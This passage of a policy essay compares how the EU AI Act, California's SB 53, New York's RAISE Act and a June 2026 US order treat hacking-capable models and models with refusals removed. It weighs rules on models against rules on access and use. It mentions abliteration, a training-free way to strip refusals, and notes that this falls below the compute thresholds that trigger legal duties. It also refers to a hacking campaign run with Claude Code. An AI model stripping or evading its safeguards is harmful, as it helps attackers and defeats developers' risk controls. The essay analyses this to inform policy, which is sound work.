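| EU AI Act, systemic-risk duties (in force) | Covered | Covered as the same model | Not covered unless the Commission designates it | Original developer covered if the model qualifies; the person who altered it usually not |
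| California's SB 53 (in force) and New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Covered | Covered | Not covered | Original developer covered if large enough; the person who altered it not |
| US order of June 2026 (in force, voluntary) | Covered if the NSA designates the model | Covered if the NSA designates the model | Covered only if closed and above the secret threshold | Left out |
| Computer-crime law (in force) | Applies to anyone who uses it for a crime | Same | Same; some countries also punish supplying it for crime | Same |

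The small hacking model falls well below the computing thresholds. A common estimate of the computation used in training is six times the number of weights times the number of tokens in the training text. For a model with 32 billion weights trained on 15 trillion tokens, about as many as Meta used for Llama 3.1, that comes to 2.9 × 10²⁴ operations. This is less than a third of the EU's threshold and about 3% of California's.

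Training a model to hack adds little to the total computing power used to train it, because a narrow skill takes little training to learn. A few hundred recorded sessions were enough to improve the CTF-Dojo models. Lawmakers could lower the computing-power thresholds, but the lower thresholds would also cover many harmless models of the same size.

Removing a model's refusals needs even less computing power. Abliteration, one way to do it, requires no training, so it can never reach the EU's one-third mark. California's law would not cover the person who did it either, because it regulates people who train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. Yet removing refusals may matter more to a criminal than any other change, so the original developer's duties are important. The EU exempts some open models from paperwork, but not those with systemic risk. The developer of a powerful open model therefore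 has to assess the danger before releasing it, including the danger that somebody will remove its refusals.

The first two columns are nearly identical, although Fable 5 and Mythos 5 will do very different things for their users. Treating them so similarly avoids one of the errors in the public debate, since a developer can't escape the rules by renaming a restricted version. But the safeguards then matter only in the developer's risk assessment and release decisions. None of these laws requires a company to check the identity of people who want a model with its safeguards lifted. OpenAI and Anthropic do so under their own policies, which they could change.

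### The case for regulating the model

A rule that applies to the model makes its developer test it before anyone can misuse it. This matters because the model's weights hold most of its knowledge about attacks, and safeguards can fail and accounts can be stolen. Few companies can afford to train the most capable models, so a government can inspect their models more easily than it can watch millions of users. For open-weight models, inspection may be able to prevent harm only before release.

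The best argument against restricting a particular model is that the restriction soon stops working. Open models have been only months behind the leading closed ones at hacking, so an attacker can wait for them to catch up or use another model. Meanwhile, honest customers lose a useful tool, as defenders did under the export order.

This reply is a strong argument against a ban but a weaker one against a duty to test. A few months' delay is useful if software makers spend it repairing flaws, and testing takes nothing away from them. The Congressional Research Service raises the more practical concern that, under the voluntary version in the June order, developers may decline to take part or the review may be too short to find the risks.

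The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA both sets the evaluation standard and decides whether a model meets it, so no outside expert can catch a mistake. It proposes that government-funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, assess the standards. These centres already have secure facilities and don't depend on AI companies for money, though involving them would take extra time.

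### The case for regulating access and use

Using an exploit against a company's systems can be a service or a crime, depending only on whether the user has permission. A rule about models cannot take that into account. With the intrusion-software controls, lawmakers tried to define harmful tools by their design, but they accidentally restricted researchers and had to add exceptions based on users and their intentions. Rules on access and use start from those differences, so they can punish criminals without restricting legitimate security testing.

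But prosecutors usually act after the damage is done, and only when police can identify and reach the offender. Hacking was already illegal during the Claude Code campaign, and a state-backed group abroad has little reason to fear an American prosecutor. Criminal law also doesn't require developers to test their models or protect the weights. Vetted access can prevent some attacks, but only with models that a company controls, and most ARTEX users chose other models.

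These weaknesses are a reason to add duties for developers while keeping rules about access. The June order combines testing with selecting trusted partners, but the government has published criteria for neither. The Federation of American Scientists wants the US standards institute, NIST, to publish what an organisation must do to qualify as a trusted partner. A hospital or a small security company could then check whether it was eligible, and outsiders could tell whether officials were choosing partners for their role in defence or for their political connections.
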